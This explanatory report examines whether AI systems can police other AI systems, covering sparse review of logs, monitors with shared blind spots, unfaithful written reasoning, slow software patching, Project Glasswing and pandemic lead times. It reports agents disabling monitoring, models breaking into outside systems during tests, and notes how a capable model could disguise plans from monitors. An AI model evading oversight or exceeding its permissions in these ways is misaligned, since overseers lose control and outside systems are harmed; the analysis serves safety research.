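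Anthropic reviews records of its staff's use of AI after the fact. It checked only 0.2% of some activity, including the tests in which its own models broke into outside systems. At that rate, a bad record has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed, and there would have to be about 350 bad records for an even chance of catching one. A tenfold efficiency gain would let Anthropic check 2% with the same amount of computing, but only if the amount of activity stayed the same. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. If that is right, the protection will weaken as the models improve.

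Agents may also interfere with monitoring directly. The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring systems twice in October 2026.

### Do models from different developers fail differently?

METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to check one set of copies with another. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days at OpenAI's offices, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another copy to review the same behavior, and it suggested the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying. METR saw no sign that either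 copy had lied but couldn't rule out deception elsewhere.

Optimists reply that defenders can use more than one model. If developers train their models differently, the models should have different blind spots, so one could catch what another misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 19% of violations. Both would miss the same violation only 3.6% of the time if their misses were independent, but the second monitor would add nothing if they shared the same blind spots.

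The 19% comes from a simulation in which AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra, a closely related model. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given a record of GPT-6 Astra's actions. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. The result doesn't settle whether another company's model would do better, because OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. The published figures also don't include the number of records tested or the reason the monitor got worse.

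Models from different companies share some failings. Anthropic reported that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. These incidents give reason to doubt that only one company's copies would misbehave at a time. Models that cheat in similar ways might still be good at catching each other, but there is little evidence on this. Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, so rival companies can cooperate on such checks.

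### Using older models as monitors

Developers can also have an older model watch a newer one. They might trust the older model because they have used it for longer, or because it isn't capable enough to carry out an elaborate deception. Anthropic already uses monitors that are weaker than the models they watch. The cost of running a model with a given level of ability falls quickly, which makes this kind of monitoring more affordable. If last year's model costs a tenth as much to run as the new one, a company could assign a copy of it to watch each copy of the new model and add only about 10% to its computing bill.

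A weaker monitor can catch a stronger model if the stronger model writes down its plans. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did this, and OpenAI found that monitors reading their reasoning were very good at flagging what they were doing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this method would fail if a model's written thoughts didn't match its actions, so it advises developers not to train models to make their reasoning look good.

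Models' written reasoning is already incomplete. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described by Exame, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Later research found that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it, so those figures may make the reasoning look less faithful than it is. In other tests, monitors that read the reasoning found problems they would have missed from actions alone.

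AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Anthropic also expects that improving monitoring will get harder as models advance, and says its pre-release checks gave no warning of the misbehavior behind its incidents. If newer models stop revealing their plans in writing, an older monitor will have to judge them by their actions, which a more capable model could disguise as ordinary work.

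## Whether defenders can act in time

Defenders can still lose by acting too late, even if all their AI copies work faithfully. Cheaper inference speeds up thinking, but defenders may also have to wait for a volunteer to read a report or for a hospital to find a quiet night to restart its computers. The best data on these delays come from software repair.

### The steps of a software repair

Somebody has to find a flaw, confirm it is real and write a fix. The developer then releases the fix, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. The table splits a hypothetical 40-day repair into these steps.

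| Step | What it depends on | Days now | Finding 10 times faster | Finding, confirming and fixing 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Searching code | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Confirm | Reproducing the flaw and judging whether it matters | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Write the fix | Coding and testing | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Release | The developer's approval and schedule | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Install | Each user's own tests and downtime | 15 | 15 | 15 |
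| Total | | 40 | 31 | 22 |

Finding flaws ten times faster cuts the total from 40 days to 31. If AI copies also confirmed and fixed them ten times faster, the total would fall to 22 days. Cheap inference alone couldn't bring it below 20, because release and installation have to wait for people.

It is less clear how much of the confirming and fixing AI can take over. A copy can often confirm a flaw by attacking a test version of the program. But CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that supports open-source software, points out that a finding may not be a security flaw. For example, an attacker gains nothing from a bug that only someone with full control of the machine can trigger. Judging one report can take hours to days. AI copies can also write fixes. Anthropic's *Claude Security* scans a company's code and drafts repairs, but a person still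 has to approve each fix before it ships. A company could skip that check, but it would risk breaking something its customers use.

The 31-day figure also depends on every report getting immediate attention. Faster searching produces more reports, which can pile up. If a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, can check ten reports a week and AI raises the number arriving from eight to 80, the backlog grows by 70 a week. After ten weeks, a new report waits behind about 700 others, which is more than a year's work. Finding flaws ten times faster could therefore make the average repair slower.

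### The race after the fix comes out

Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the versions of a program from before and after it was fixed. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix then has to do so before the attackers exploit the flaw.

In the 40-day example, users take 15 days to install the fix. If attackers need 10 days to turn it into a working attack, users are exposed for five days. After a tenfold gain for both sides, the attackers need one day and the users still need 15, so the exposure lasts 14 days. It has almost tripled, even though the ratio of aligned to rogue copies hasn't changed.

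Several companies measure how this race is going. Rapid7 (2026) tracks how long serious flaws take to reach the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses data on attacks against its customers' and users' machines. VulnCheck counts flaws already under attack when they became public (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). On the defenders' side, Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reports figures from the ratings company Moody's, and Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports figures from Synack, which tests companies' security.

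| Data | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication of a serious flaw to CISA's list | 5 days, down from 8.5 a year earlier |
| CrowdSec | Exploited flaws that attackers used within a week of publication | 63% |
| VulnCheck, via Infosecurity Magazine | Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 29% in 2025, up from 24% |
| Moody's, via Poireault | Median time to patch a flaw known to be exploited | 87 days |
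| Synack, via Help Net Security | Average time to repair a flaw | 38 days in 2025, down from 63 |

Attackers typically start within days, while defenders typically take about three months to repair an exploited flaw. Synack's figures show that defenders can speed up, though companies that pay for regular testing are probably quicker than most. Installing fixes faster would not have prevented the first attacks on the 29% of flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication. Defenders would have had to find those flaws first.

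The data cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority. VulnCheck found 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, when 48,244 flaws were published. If defenders could predict which flaws attackers would exploit, they could concentrate on those.

*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) uses CISA's list and reaches a very different number. Across 1,656 flaws, the median gap between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and for 47% it was more than a year. This is partly because CISA started the list in 2021 and added many older flaws, and a flaw can join the list long after it is first attacked. Studies of recently published flaws, in turn, leave out any that attackers will only start using years from now. Both results can be true, and Heaton found that 13% of the flaws were exploited by the day of publication. His result also means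 that a company could prevent many attacks by finishing its old repairs, without having to act fast.

AI doesn't seem to be causing most of this speed yet. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure, but AI played an operational part in only 8% of threat reports (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). So the defenders' three-month delay was already a problem before cheap AI copies had much effect on attackers.

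### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt to give defenders a head start began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced it would let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview before the public could. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

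The partners soon found more flaws than most had ever dealt with. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, says about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. By July, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some partners. All these figures are the companies' own counts, and the 129,000 flaws were found but not necessarily fixed.

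Repairs are easier to track in open-source software, which Anthropic itself searched. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded what it showed in May.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
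| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

For every flaw that maintainers patched over those five months, Anthropic's models found 28 new candidate flaws and the company sent maintainers between six and seven new reports. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check candidates by hand, and they had finished 6,376 by November. The company calls this checking the rate-limiting step. Some maintainers also asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

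At the pace of those months, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws still open, even if no more arrived. That estimate is probably too long, because Anthropic can't see every repair, patches lag behind reports, and some reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

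Sources disagree on how many of the reported flaws are real. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked. In a test of OSS Scanner, the free service Anthropic launched in October to scan open-source projects, 85 of 97 findings met its criteria for disclosure (Pogorelec, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, judged that 19 of the 34 reports he had checked weren't security flaws and that six were minor (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Experts have searched curl for years, so it may have had fewer real flaws left to find than most programs. OSS Scanner leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are already short of time.

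The sharpest criticism comes from Patrick Garrity in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September, based on entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard shows 629 known patches, but both figures are small next to the number of findings. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and he doubts that the rest were ever very dangerous. That inference is weak, because attackers exploit only about 2% of all published flaws, and defenders look for flaws to keep anyone from exploiting them.

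By Garrity's count, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two on September 8 to 1,670 on November 2. He thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If so, attackers could find it too, and each week in the queue adds to the risk.

Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws so that attackers can't use them, which makes its claims hard to check. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the company was asking for trust, found something "fishy" in the data and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slow cases.

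### Where repair has become faster

The best public test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, the DARPA contest with the $152 repairs, which finished in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and fix flaws in open-source programs without human help. By DARPA's account, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, taking about 45 minutes per repair on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced fixes for 11 of them.

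Forty-five minutes is less than 0.05% of the 87 days that Moody's found. The contest ended when a system submitted a working fix, so it covered finding, confirming and fixing flaws but not releasing or installing the fixes. The contest shows that cheap AI can cut the time in the first three rows of the 40-day table to almost nothing, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

Companies that own their code have since come closer to that speed. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source program. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a company chooses which flaws to fix and may start with easy ones. But Anthropic plausibly explains the gap by saying that companies were fixing their own code, while volunteers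 maintain much open-source software and have to coordinate with whoever reports a flaw.

More money for maintainers would help where volunteers' limited time holds up fixes. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. That is an eighth of the $100 million in model credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing. Partners can use the credits to write fixes as well as find flaws, but the fixes still need a maintainer's judgment.

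Developers gain the most time by searching for flaws before they release a program. If they fix a flaw then, no patch has to be released and installed, so only the first 20 days of the example apply, and a tenfold speedup cuts them to two. Many Glasswing partners now run such checks. Breunig, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, expects this to become a separate stage of programming, in which AI searches for flaws until the budget runs out. He argues that human input limits how fast people can develop a program, while money limits how thoroughly they can secure it. Cheaper inference would therefore bring the full gain to new programs, but much less to the old ones that most organizations still run.

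### Repairs that nobody installs

Software can stay in use long after people know it is unsafe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak gives the example of MD5, a formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint so that people can check whether somebody has altered the file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 by 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it 16 years later, in 2020. Better formulas already existed, so more thinking would have made little difference.

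Barak uses the example in his case against waiting for an AI researcher to solve the safety problem. He argues that discoveries about software flaws would be useless without a system for sending signed updates to people's machines, and that people have to build such systems in advance. He also expects human institutions to adapt more slowly than AI improves.

Automatic updates cut the 15 days of installation to hours for a phone or a browser. They are harder to use on a factory controller or a hospital scanner, because the owner may have to test every change or stop the machine. Anthropic's May update recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

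### Vaccines and other physical defenses

Physical defenses have even more steps that faster thinking can't shorten. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020, and Moderna had finalized its vaccine's design within two days. Britain began vaccinating the public, with a different company's vaccine, on December 8, about 11 months after the genome came out. If AI had made the design work ten times faster, it would have saved less than two days.

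Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. AI might shorten them somewhat, for instance by speeding up analysis, but volunteers' bodies still need weeks to develop immunity and factories still need time to produce doses. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow, because an unchecked epidemic that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time.

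People can put some defenses in place before an attack, so they don't have to develop them during one. Stored masks and clean air in buildings work against many pathogens, including ones nobody has identified yet.

### Using the lead time

Several proposals aim to make good use of the period before dangerous abilities spread, which Heim and Pilz call the critical period. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls it an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She thinks trying to stop the spread altogether would require very intrusive controls and probably fail, so society should use the buffer to prepare for when these abilities become common.

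Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), write that such preparation could include measures that make a harmful use less likely, stop it from doing harm, or limit the damage afterward. For a hospital facing AI-assisted hackers, these might be prosecuting the gangs, updating its network and keeping offline copies of patient records. The copies are useful however quickly the attackers move, as long as the hospital makes them before the attack.

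*Staged release* means giving a new model to defenders before the general public. Glasswing did this, and in October 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a program that has three levels of access. Security teams can apply for help with defensive work, organizations that run authorized test attacks face fewer restrictions, and a small group that tests systems such as power grids faces the fewest. CNA reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the last group.

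The main weakness of staged release is that it reaches too few defenders. By June, roughly 200 organizations had access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools. Each new user also adds a way for the model to leak. Developers of widely used programs are a sensible first choice because one repair can protect many others, but their customers still have to install it. Soon after the launch, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned that existing repair processes weren't built for this many vulnerabilities and that attackers would gain more than defenders, according to IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026).

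All of these proposals also require someone to notice the dangerous ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that developers may miss some abilities, which are then discovered only after many people, including criminals, can use the model. In that case, the buffer ends before anyone starts to prepare.

### Shrinking leads and slow attackers

Critics of these plans can point out that lead times are getting shorter. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading models at hacking has fallen since 2025. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and GPT-5.5 had already matched an early version of Mythos in one of AISI's tests.

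Shortening defenders' lead cuts their useful time by a larger proportion, because installing fixes takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose organizations take 87 days to install a fix, in line with Moody's median. With a six-month lead, fixes released in the first 93 days are in place before the ability spreads. With a four-month lead, only fixes released in the first 33 days are. Cutting the lead by a third therefore cuts the useful part by almost two thirds. Defenders may have no lead at all against a copy of the leading model that escapes from its developer.

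Optimists reply that attackers face delays too. Criminals have to learn new tools, choose victims and move stolen money, and many have little reason to change methods that still work. Rapid7 found that 44% of the break-ins it investigated in 2025 began with a valid account that lacked proper login checks. Attackers who can log in with a stolen password don't need newly discovered flaws. This helps explain why the surge in flaws found by AI hasn't yet led to a similar surge in attacks. It is less reassuring about a rogue AI, which has no staff to train and could switch all its copies to a new method at once.

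In biology, a rogue AI would face many of the same laboratory delays as a human group. But an attacker can finish its slow steps in secret before the defenders start theirs. If building a pathogen takes six months and a vaccine takes 11, defenders who learn of the threat only when the pathogen is released have to wait 11 months for a vaccine. If a check on DNA orders reveals the project after one month, they can start five months before the release and have a vaccine six months after it.
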